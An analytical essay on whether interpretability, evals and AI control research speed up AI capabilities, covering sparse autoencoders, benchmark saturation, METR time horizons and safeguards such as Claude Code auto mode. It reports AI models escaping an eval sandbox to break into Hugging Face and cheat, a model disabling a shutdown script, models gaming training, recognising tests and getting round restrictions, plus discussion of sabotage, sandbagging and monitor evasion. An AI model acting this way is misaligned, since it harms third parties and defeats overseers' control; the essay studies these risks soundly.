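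In August 2023 Segerie published a long attack on the case for interpretability. He went through twenty ways it might reduce risk and rejected most of them. The list came from Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. At the time, Segerie had never seen anyone in industry use interpretability, although a commenter who had worked on computer vision had seen it used.

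Segerie's technical complaint was that even small successes took enormous effort and left most of the model unexplained. One well-known study traced how GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by later standards, completes a sentence with "Mary" instead of "John". It didn't explain why those two names were the candidates. In another study, researchers revised their account of a two-layer model four times and still recovered only 86% of its performance. Segerie also thought interpretability was a poor guide to what future systems would do, because it tended to explain phenomena people had already discovered by other means.

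A commenter pointed out that when researchers replace part of a model with their explanation of it, the resulting model usually performs worse than a far smaller one, even if they chose the part that was easiest to explain. Someone who fully understood the part could replace it without making the model perform worse.

Ngo objected to Segerie's style of argument because nobody can see how a technique would help until someone invents it. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed that catching deception with interpretability was very hard but thought the alternatives were harder. One alternative, which Segerie had suggested, was to read what the systems wrote. He expected the first human-level systems to reason largely in English, so he thought this would be much easier than decoding their activations.

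He later became more hopeful about interpretability, mainly because of a new tool, the sparse autoencoder.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

A single activation in a language model usually helps represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to separate them. It learns a large dictionary of features and describes each set of activations as a combination of a few features. If it works well, each feature stands for something a person can recognise, such as a question mark or a reference to violence.

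Researchers mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt the original activations from a few features. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* argues that nobody can tell whether such research is improving understanding unless it leads to measurable gains on a task that matters in the real world.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with linear probes at detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. It learns the weights from labelled examples, so nobody needs to know what any activation means.

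The model was Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The training set had 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts, many of which the researchers made misleading. They added jailbreaks to harmful prompts and made other harmful-looking prompts innocent by asking only how many words the text contained. Another 3,850 prompts came from different sources and used different tricks, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capitals. The researchers expected SAEs to do well on these unfamiliar prompts because a probe that relied on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

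They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE results were worse:

- A probe that used the single best SAE feature couldn't even fit the training examples.
- Probes that used about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones.
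- Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The SAEs also lost information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on activations that an SAE had rebuilt, its score fell by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, to about 0.95. At that score, the probe puts one pair in twenty in the wrong order, compared with one in a thousand for the probe trained on the original activations.

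SAEs did help in one way, by revealing flaws in the data. An early version of the experiment seemed to be going well until the researchers noticed that one of the best SAE features responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could succeed without detecting harm. The researchers corrected this and other flaws, which also helped the linear probe, so the comparison is a little unfair to SAEs.

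*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reached similar conclusions across many datasets. SAEs sometimes outperformed ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods did not consistently improve results. Simple methods could also find faults in the data about as well as SAEs.

Smith and colleagues don't know why SAEs did badly. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or their SAEs may have missed the relevant ones. They say this failure alone would not have changed their plans, but other groups had also found that SAEs did poorly at steering models and removing knowledge from them. So the team made SAE research a lower priority and kept SAEs as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour.

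SAEs have since proved useful for that kind of exploration. In 2025, OpenAI researchers used one to examine a version of GPT-4o that had learned to game its training. The model gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but a feature they associated with a toxic persona was more active in it than in the original model.

None of these tests measured whether SAEs could make a model more capable. A fair comparison on a safety task was enough to show that SAEs, the field's most popular tool, were less useful than researchers had hoped.

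### The turn to practical tests

By 2025 Nanda had concluded that the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead, Wiblin reported after interviewing him. Nanda no longer saw a way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which he wrote with seven colleagues, describes what his team did instead.

The team now starts with a goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as stopping models from behaving differently in tests. It then chooses a "proxy task", something measurable on today's models that should track progress towards the goal. Even curiosity-driven projects must produce a checkable prediction, and the team tries to find out within about two weeks whether an idea is promising. The result must also make sense outside interpretability. For example, showing that steering with a vector increases blackmail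 is better evidence than showing that a feature "seems to represent" awareness of being tested.

Google DeepMind also advises researchers to try the simplest method first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team found the cause by reading the model's written reasoning, without having to examine its activations. The model was confused about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

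The team accepts that a proxy task can mislead. A lie detector that only picks up the thought "I should lie now" would do well on a test full of such thoughts but miss lies told without that thought.

Ngo was sceptical in the discussion that followed, because he thought that choosing research for its expected impact within about ten years would steer people away from important science, whose uses are hard to foresee. He wanted more work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and regretted that many safety researchers no longer seemed to be attempting it. Interpretability and agent foundations were almost the only parts of AI safety that seemed reliably good to him.

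Rohin Shah, a colleague of Nanda's, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from people solving one practical problem after another, and that such work could well prevent a catastrophe. Ngo answered that whether it did would depend partly on luck. Another commenter observed that open-ended curiosity had also helped create the danger from AI.

The SAE work supports the pragmatists' view that researchers can spend a long time improving a measure that means little. Google DeepMind says it learned little in its first six months of SAE research about whether SAEs would reach their goal. But practical tests on current models can't show whether a deeper theory is possible, and Ngo's complaint is about work that nobody will attempt if every project has to prove useful so quickly.

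### Reading thoughts that models don't write down

A year later, Anthropic's team made a similar change. Its main aim had been to break models down into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce behaviour. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of this kind had proved difficult, and that the team was now concentrating on work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with broader research on how models think.

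One reason is that models are putting less of their thinking into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading what models write, which was Segerie's alternative to interpretability, is therefore becoming less dependable.

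The other reason is that models have misbehaved in the real world. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to hide actions that the model had been told not to take. Investigators then want to know what the model was thinking, which its written reasoning may not reveal.

Tools that translate activations into ordinary language have proved more practical than a full explanation of a model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) introduced one such tool. It produces text, whereas earlier tools, including SAEs, produced complicated results that a specialist had to interpret. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind on models in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

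Interpretability has therefore become useful mostly for safety tasks. It has exposed misbehaviour that ordinary tests missed, and a leading developer runs monitors based on it every day. The evidence that it improves performance is weaker, and the best examples date from 2022 and 2023. A company interested only in capability gains would have had little reason to build these monitors.

### Whether to publish

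Soares has long supported interpretability and thinks it is some of the best safety research that many people can share. But in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he warned that it should not all stay public. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. However, he expected any true science of AI, including interpretability, to reach such insights before it did enough for safety. Researchers would need to start working in private before they reached those insights, and he proposed a network of people at different organisations who would share their findings with each other and promise not to use them to build stronger AI.

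On this view, interpretability may have produced few capability gains only because researchers don't yet understand models well enough to improve them. One researcher thought that detecting deception properly would require enough understanding to write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training a model. Anyone who could do that could probably build far better models, since engineers found today's designs largely by trial and error. Habryka suggested that the danger could also grow as models become more expensive, because engineers can afford fewer experiments and may turn to interpretability for ideas.

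Others thought the worry was overdone. Ngo thought it was clearly good to publish almost all interpretability research. Nanda thought researchers should ask whether a result would directly help someone build a more capable model, but that trying to trace every indirect effect would paralyse them. He cared more about what earned researchers status, and said he would be sad if it was making models better instead of understanding them. Another researcher pointed out that most methods for making a model easier to interpret had made it less capable.

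As a compromise, researchers could decide case by case. If a result might suggest a new architecture or training method, they could first show it to a few trusted colleagues. They could freely publish a result that only finds another circuit or detects a particular behaviour. Publishing a detector carries a different risk, because a company could train a model to evade it, as with any other safety test. A few results will probably cause most of the good or harm, so a long run of harmless papers doesn't show that the next one will be harmless.

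Secrecy would do more harm if interpretability depends on good tools than if it depends on a few great insights. A commenter on Soares's post compared the tools to cars and to the software libraries that AI researchers use, which improved because thousands of people used them, complained and made small changes. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in return for tools that let everyone look inside their models. By the earlier calculation, if X is 10, the tools would have to add at least 60 months of safety progress to justify that.

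No interpretability research published so far seems to have brought advanced AI anything like six months closer. H3 and Hyena made some models cheaper to run, but better designs soon followed. Soares was worried about interpretability succeeding to a degree that it hasn't yet, and both Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from seeking the complete understanding that he thought would be dangerous.

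## Evals: safety tests that became targets for developers

Running an eval doesn't change a model, so the lack of an immediate capability gain isn't evidence against the eval. But a good eval can have a capability externality, because developers can use it to decide what to improve next. The gain then comes months later, through the work of people who didn't help write the eval.

### How a test steers development

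A test turns a goal that is too vague to train towards, such as "make the model better at programming", into a specific one, such as "solve more of these 500 programming problems". A developer can then raise the model's score in several ways.

The most direct way to train a model toward a test is reinforcement learning, which needs a reward for each attempt. If a computer can mark the test, a developer can write thousands of similar problems and train the model on them, using the computer's marks as the reward. A developer can also try several mixtures of training data and keep the one that produces the highest score. If the questions are public, they may end up in the text that companies collect for training, so a model can learn the answers before it is tested, even if nobody intended it to.

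When a company trains several versions of a model and keeps the one that scores highest on a test, the score rises by more than ability does. Suppose it trains ten versions whose true abilities vary with a standard deviation of 2 points on the test, and luck adds an error with the same standard deviation. On average, the highest scorer will be about 4.4 points above the mean, but only about 2.2 of those points will be a real gain in ability.

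David Rein, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, describes what usually happens to a benchmark in the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026). Models do badly at first, developers improve them, and eventually the scores reach 100%, or as close to it as mistakes in the test allow. The test then can't show which of two good models is better.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that several measures of capability started rising faster around when the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. It warned that the speedup may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check, because checkable tasks are natural targets for reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that tests steer development, but code and math problems were easy to check before they appeared in benchmarks, so developers might have targeted them anyway.

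### GPQA

In 2023, Rein and seven colleagues published GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to the benchmark directory LabIndex, it was designed for experiments on scalable oversight. These need questions that a human supervisor can't answer or look up but that have a known answer, so that researchers can tell whether the supervision worked. GPQA has both properties. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with PhDs get 65% right, and skilled non-experts get only 34% even with web access, compared with 25% for guessing.

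A researcher might let a non-expert question a model and then choose an answer. If the model is honest and the non-expert's accuracy rises well above 34%, the method helps. The researcher could then tell the model to argue for a wrong answer and see whether the non-expert notices.

Developers began using the questions for a simpler purpose, to show how much science their models knew. They reported scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions, when they released new models, and Epoch AI now checks those reports against its own runs. GPT-4 scored about 39% in 2023. By late 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, and the three best results on Artificial Analysis's list were within one point of each other, or two questions. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated, according to its *GPQA Diamond* page. LabIndex cites an estimate that 5–10% of the questions are invalid.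 If that is right, the realistic maximum is around 95%, and the top models can raise their scores further only by matching mistakes in the answer key.

GPQA may nevertheless have become better suited to its original purpose, which was to study how people can supervise models that know more than they do. In 2023 GPT-4 scored only about 5 points higher than the non-experts who were supposed to supervise it, so it hardly counted as such a model. The gap is now about 60 points. High scores make GPQA useless for ranking models, but researchers can still use it to study oversight if they sometimes have the model argue for the wrong side.

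Developers' use of safety tests as targets is well documented, but it is unclear how much this affected capabilities. Companies wanted models that were good at science anyway, so a rising score doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the test.

### SWE-bench Verified

In SWE-bench, which academic researchers released in 2023, a model gets a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and has to fix the code. Hidden tests then check that the fix works and hasn't broken anything else.

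OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench for its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking catastrophic risks from its models. The ability to do software engineering unaided was a key part of the framework's "medium" risk level for autonomy. But many of the test's problems were unfair, so models looked less capable, and therefore less risky, than they were. According to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 problems, three to each problem, and threw out 68.3% of them. It worked with the original researchers to release 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified, and thanked its Preparedness team for supporting the work.

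GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the old test to 33.2% on the new one, though the model hadn't changed. The old test had understated the model's ability, which could have hidden a danger, and OpenAI corrected that error. The correction also made the test more useful to anyone building a coding product, because a failure was now more likely to be caused by the model than by the test. Making a safety test more accurate usually makes it a more accurate development tool too, if safety researchers and developers are measuring the same ability.

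The best score rose from 74.9% in about August 2025 to 80.9% six months later. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many Chinese developers competed for small leads.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the score and advised other companies to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. First, engineers examined 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the hidden tests required a function name that the fault report never mentioned. Second, every leading model OpenAI examined had seen some of the problems or answers in training. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, could quote a programmer's comment from one of the original fixes word for word.

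About 82 of the 500 problems (16.4%) are flawed. If the rest are sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6%, 2.7 points above the best score at the time. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible. Those are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months. Nobody knows how many of them the model would have missed if it hadn't remembered the answers, but a lead of a point or two clearly meant very little.

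The Decoder notes that OpenAI may also have had a strategic motive, since a leaked test can make rivals' models look better than they are. But the flaws are specific enough for others to check.

OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then began examining that test for faults too. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), whose director advises researchers to watch for side effects on capabilities, also adopted the test. CAIS explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that the aim is to monitor capabilities and inform discussions of safety, so a company and a safety organisation can follow the same score for opposite reasons.

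### METR's time horizons

METR's main worry is that AI systems will take over most AI research. Rein thinks progress could then become too fast for people to evaluate or supervise new systems properly. To see how close this is, METR wanted a measure that would last longer than an ordinary benchmark.

It times skilled people on a range of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human time, at which the curve predicts success half the time. The curve can be written as:

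chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and k is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 2-hour task, 50% on an 8-hour task and 33% on a 16-hour task. All of these times are for a person, and the model itself usually takes much less.

When Rein was interviewed in September 2025, the best models had time horizons of about two hours, and horizons had doubled about every seven months over the previous five or six years. He said METR would become a lot more concerned at roughly 40 hours, a working week. But in May 2026 METR warned that its tasks couldn't give reliable measurements above 16 hours, so it needed longer ones to tell when a model had reached 40. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities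 are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added much longer tasks, and some that were more open-ended, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Rein says METR chose these fields partly because they matter for the risks it studies and partly because a computer can mark the answers. Another reason was that AI developers were already concentrating on them. So the developers' focus had at least some influence on the test.

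Developers know about the results. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople endlessly reposting the chart. *How to game the METR plot* argues that developers are trying to improve on tasks like METR's. That is probably true, but they would want better coding agents even without METR.

There is better evidence that developers have adopted human task length as a measure of progress. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", defined partly by the ability to do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI published more measurements in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents finished, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. OpenAI therefore used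 human working time both to set a goal and to report progress. That falls well short of showing that it trained models to do well on METR's tasks, some of which METR keeps private.

### Tests that developers gain little by optimising

A developer has much less to gain from a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. A lower score is safer, and the developer can lower it by removing knowledge or training the model to refuse, but most customers won't pay for either. Tests for deception or sabotage are similar. Developers want to pass them because a bad result is embarrassing and may delay a release. But training a model to pass such a test is more likely to produce one that only looks safe than to make dangerous AI arrive sooner. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, behaved well largely because it recognised the tests.

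Cybersecurity is an exception among the dangerous abilities. The skill that lets an attacker break into a system also lets its owner find and repair the weakness, and AI companies offer tools for doing this. A developer could therefore use a cybersecurity eval to guide improvements to its products.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an extreme case of a test becoming a target. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts how models taking an internal cybersecurity eval broke out of their isolated test environment. They got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and took information that helped them cheat on the eval. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The score alone would have misled a developer about the models' ability to solve the set problems, though the break-in was strong evidence of what they could do.

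CSIS wants evals of dangerous abilities to measure how much closer a model brings a particular person to causing harm, compared with the tools that person already has. It cites a study in which non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the group with the model would have. But in a laboratory trial of mid-2025 models with 153 participants, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed a series of practical steps. So a test can be a poor guide to danger even if it gives developers almost nothing to optimise.

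### Faster capabilities or earlier warnings

People who think evals speed up capabilities can point to companies competing over scores, and to models that had seen the answers in training. Neither shows how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive because of evals. Businesses pay well for coding agents, so companies would have built them without SWE-bench Verified and could have written their own private tests. It seems plausible that a shared public test still helped, because each company could see when a rival had found something that worked, but nobody appears to have measured this.

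An evaluator can also discover things that would help other companies. METR investigated how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. The company also has a commercial interest in keeping its methods from competitors, so its explanation doesn't prove that the danger was large. Still, an eval report can have a capability externality even if the eval never becomes a training target.

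Evals have also led companies to act. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards to stop the model from helping with biological weapons, because its tests could no longer rule out the need for them. The laboratory trial suggests that models of that period may not have helped novices much in practice, but the tests served as an early warning that let the company act while the danger was still uncertain.

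Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, roughly defined as making overall progress twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much. The company wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it might meet this threshold imminently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view, without access to the removed evidence. The outside assessment gave people grounds to dispute a company's account of itself, although they couldn't check most of what the assessors had seen.

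There is less evidence that governments act on evals. In 2026, CSIS was still recommending that US agencies require repeated evals of the advanced AI systems they buy. The benefit of evals is better documented than the harm, but only by a few examples, most of which concern dangerous abilities rather than general ones. A new public test of coding ability needs a stronger justification than a test for sabotage, because companies are more likely to train towards the coding test and already have many other ways to measure coding.

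### What makes an eval real

An eval is real safety research if its results change someone's decisions and predict how models behave outside the test. It can also reveal a hidden problem to company leaders, but only if the results hold outside the test.

METR's time horizons measure the trend fairly well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated them with more allowance for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equal in difficulty for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute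 one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Predicting how models will do on real work is harder. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with what companies saw in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap probably arises because METR times people who are new to a task. A company's own researcher knows the code and may finish the same work much faster, so it counts as a shorter task. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic marking, and METR warns that models do worse on messier work. Naam's comparison is therefore a better argument against extrapolating from the horizons than against the measurements.

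Models also fall short on tests of judgement. METR asked models to design new evals, and its staff found none of the evals useful, according to Newsroom America. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability.

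An eval can also lose its value after developers start training towards it. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous, and will release the model only if that chance is below 5%. Its eval catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2.4%, so the eval changes the company's decision. But suppose the company has trained on similar tests, and the eval now catches only 20% of dangerous models. A pass then lowers the chance only to about 9%, which is too high for a release. If the company doesn't know that its eval has weakened, it will still believe the chance is 2.4% and release the model.

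## Control: making a model usable without making it better

If a company's evals suggest that a model may be dangerous, the company can hold the model back or use control. Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of control research, told 80,000 Hours that the aim is to be able to deploy and use even a badly misaligned model.

*Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes between shaping an AI system's motives and limiting its options. Control, which Ngo counted as worst-case research in *Defining alignment research*, mostly limits options, so it leaves the model's abilities unchanged. It may slow the model down, because safeguards take time and sometimes stop harmless work.

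Control therefore fails the test if "useful" means better performance. But people give more work to an agent they trust, so a company can get much more work out of a model that hasn't improved.

### Better performance and wider use

Suppose a company has 100 tasks that an AI agent could do. The company worries about what the agent might break, so it gives the agent only 40. It then adds safeguards that cost 5% of the agent's output in delays and false alarms, and now trusts the agent with 80 tasks. It gets the equivalent of:

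80 × (1 − 0.05) = 76 tasks

That is 90% more work from the same model. A before-and-after test would not show this gain, because it would give the agent the same tasks both times. On the original 40 tasks, output falls to 38, an alignment tax of 5%. With 80 tasks, the safeguards could cut the agent's output by up to half without leaving the company worse off than when it started.

Something similar has happened with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By default, it used to ask for approval before every command and file change, so users couldn't start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out. In March 2026, the company introduced a mode in which an automated check approves or blocks actions instead. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one customer describes starting an agent at 10 p.m. and finding three finished pieces of work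 in the morning.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in a test on 10,000 actions from the company's own staff, the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also uses a little extra computing power. Yet Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, among business customers who have adopted the mode, its users complete about 25% more proposed code changes. The mode may not have caused the difference, since people who choose it may already have been giving Claude more work.

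The gain also depends on how closely a user checked the agent before. Someone who approved every action by hand saves a lot of time, while someone who had switched off all the checks gets a slightly slower agent and benefits only if the safeguard prevents some damage.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows the same exchange on a larger scale. It was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI released it in September 2026 with stronger safeguards. These include monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever a customer's model uses outside tools, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says has a "significant compute cost". OpenAI also warned that the safeguards may treat legitimate work as misuse. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) says this could slow, pause or stop tasks, including some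 unrelated to cybersecurity. Customers who do such work get less from the model because of the safeguards, but they might not have had it at all without them.

Earlier in the year OpenAI had paused its own staff's access to a model built to work alone for long periods, after the model got round restrictions. The company added safeguards before restoring limited access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first version of these safeguards as deliberately conservative, and the company has since tuned them to interrupt less often. But OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. This made it behave better and probably made it more capable, so control doesn't fully explain why OpenAI restored access.

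### What customers can judge

When customers keep paying for a safeguard, that is evidence only about the failures they encounter.

Suppose an agent without safeguards makes a damaging mistake in 1 task out of 100 and sabotages 1 task out of 10,000. A customer who gives it 1,000 tasks should expect about ten mistakes, and will soon notice if a safeguard doesn't stop them. But there is about a 90% chance that none of those tasks involves sabotage. Two safeguards that stop mistakes equally well will therefore look the same to most customers, even if only one would stop sabotage. If sabotage succeeds, the customer may never find out.

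Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may be overeager and go beyond what the user wanted, or it may make an honest mistake. An outsider may have planted instructions in something it reads. Or the model may be misaligned and pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned its check to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had examples of both from its own testing. It said it didn't "currently see" misaligned models "in practice", though it tests for misalignment before each release. The check blocks a dangerous action whatever the reason, so it should also give some protection against a misaligned model. How much is uncertain, because a model that meant harm would also try to avoid the check.

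The evidence about mistakes is fairly good. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise and included one clearly dangerous command among those each tester was asked to approve. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, but the gap is very large. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

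The evidence on outside attackers is harder to interpret. An independent company made 720 attempts to hijack recent Claude models through hostile instructions, and none succeeded with the check switched on. But without the check, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest models. At that rate, an unprotected model would have about an even chance of resisting all 720 attempts, so the models' training may explain most of the result.

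Until recently the companies had seen little that looked like deliberate opposition. In March 2026 an OpenAI researcher wrote in *How we monitor internal coding agents* that the company had not yet detected any real-world sabotage, scheming or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) by the agents its staff used. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of the agents' sessions over five months. None triggered the highest level of alert, and about 1,000 triggered a moderate one, many of them because OpenAI was deliberately testing the system. These figures don't rule out subtler misbehaviour that the monitor failed to flag.

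Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers call the July break-in at Hugging Face the first real-world case of people losing control of an AI system. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* adds that Anthropic and Meta later admitted to incidents of their own. OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to cheat on a hard test, and some went ahead with the attack after reasoning that it was probably unauthorised. This was worse than an honest mistake but fell short of a long-term plan against the company.

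Even so, customers learned little from the incident about the safeguards they pay for. The model mainly responsible was never meant for release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tests ran without many of the safeguards that customers' products have, and the incident didn't affect those products or customers' data. OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with the setup it uses for ChatGPT and found that this could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That result is much better evidence of protection against a misbehaving model than any sales figure, and OpenAI got it by recreating the conditions in which the model had misbehaved.

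OpenAI now pays to monitor for a danger that most of its customers have never encountered, and so does Anthropic, using monitors built on interpretability. This shows that the companies take the danger seriously, but not that the monitors would stop a model that persistently tried to cause harm. OpenAI acknowledges that its own monitors sometimes fail in tests designed to defeat them.

### Whether safeguards speed up risky deployment

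Safeguards allow wider use of a model, which customers like but critics worry about. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?*, turn this worry into a general argument. They assume that AI systems will eventually fail, that a more powerful system will do more harm when it fails, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful before that happens. If all three assumptions are true, safety measures do more harm than good. The first is the easiest to doubt, because safeguards might work long enough for researchers to find a lasting solution.

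Jan Kulveit makes a narrower case in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025). He compares control to a dam that holds back the floods that come every one, five or ten years, but not the kind that comes every fifty. People feel safe and build houses near the river, so the big flood does more damage than it would have without the dam. He also expects control to prevent the medium-sized accidents that might persuade the public and governments to act. When safeguards stop something serious, he expects the company to announce only that its safety systems worked as designed.

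One commenter objected that companies that look for misbehaviour are more likely to find evidence that leads to action. Outsiders would never see much of the worst misbehaviour, such as sabotage of a company's own research, so if the company didn't catch it, nobody would. Another commenter compared Kulveit's position to leaving today's houses unprotected because people might build more of them.

The events of 2026 partly support each side. An accident in a place without full safeguards led OpenAI to pause some training and tighten its security, as Kulveit would predict. But OpenAI also slowed work on Astra because of what it found in testing, before the model had caused any known disaster.

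The size of the danger depends on what a company would do without safeguards. Suppose the company has 100,000 tasks, instead of 100, for the agent that makes mistakes in 1% of tasks and commits sabotage in 0.01%. The company's safeguards stop 80% of the mistakes but only 20% of the sabotage.

| | Tasks given to the agent | Damaging mistakes | Successful sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, cautious company | 40,000 | 400 | 4 |
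| Safeguards | 80,000 | 160 | 6.4 |
| No safeguards, company deploys anyway | 80,000 | 800 | 8 |

Mistakes fall sharply either way. Sabotage falls from 8 cases to 6.4 if the company would have deployed the agent anyway, but rises from 4 to 6.4 if it would have been cautious. To prevent that rise, the safeguards would have to stop at least half of the sabotage. In practice they might need to stop more, because the 40,000 extra tasks are the ones the company had thought too risky. A customer who sees only the column for mistakes would be pleased with the safeguards either way. Guest and colleagues describe this as a dangerous valley, where a product is only safe enough to sell.

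John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks control could also give companies false confidence about a different danger. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), he argues that the first AI systems able to transform research probably won't be what kills people. He expects a company to ask such a system how to align a much stronger one, get an answer that looks good but is wrong, and then build the stronger system. Safeguards against deliberate harm wouldn't help, because the AI wouldn't be trying to deceive anyone.

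Shlegeris replied that this was a reasonable account of control's limits, but not a reason to give it less than about 20% of all safety effort. He thinks stopping early systems from escaping or sabotaging research is good under almost any assumptions. A commenter asked whether methods for getting useful research out of untrustworthy AI would speed up dangerous research at least as much as they sped up alignment research. Shlegeris answered that the same objection applies to anything that gives developers more options, and that offering them better trade-offs between safety and usefulness is still a good bet. Another commenter said these methods speed up dangerous research only to the extent that the AI would otherwise have sabotaged it.

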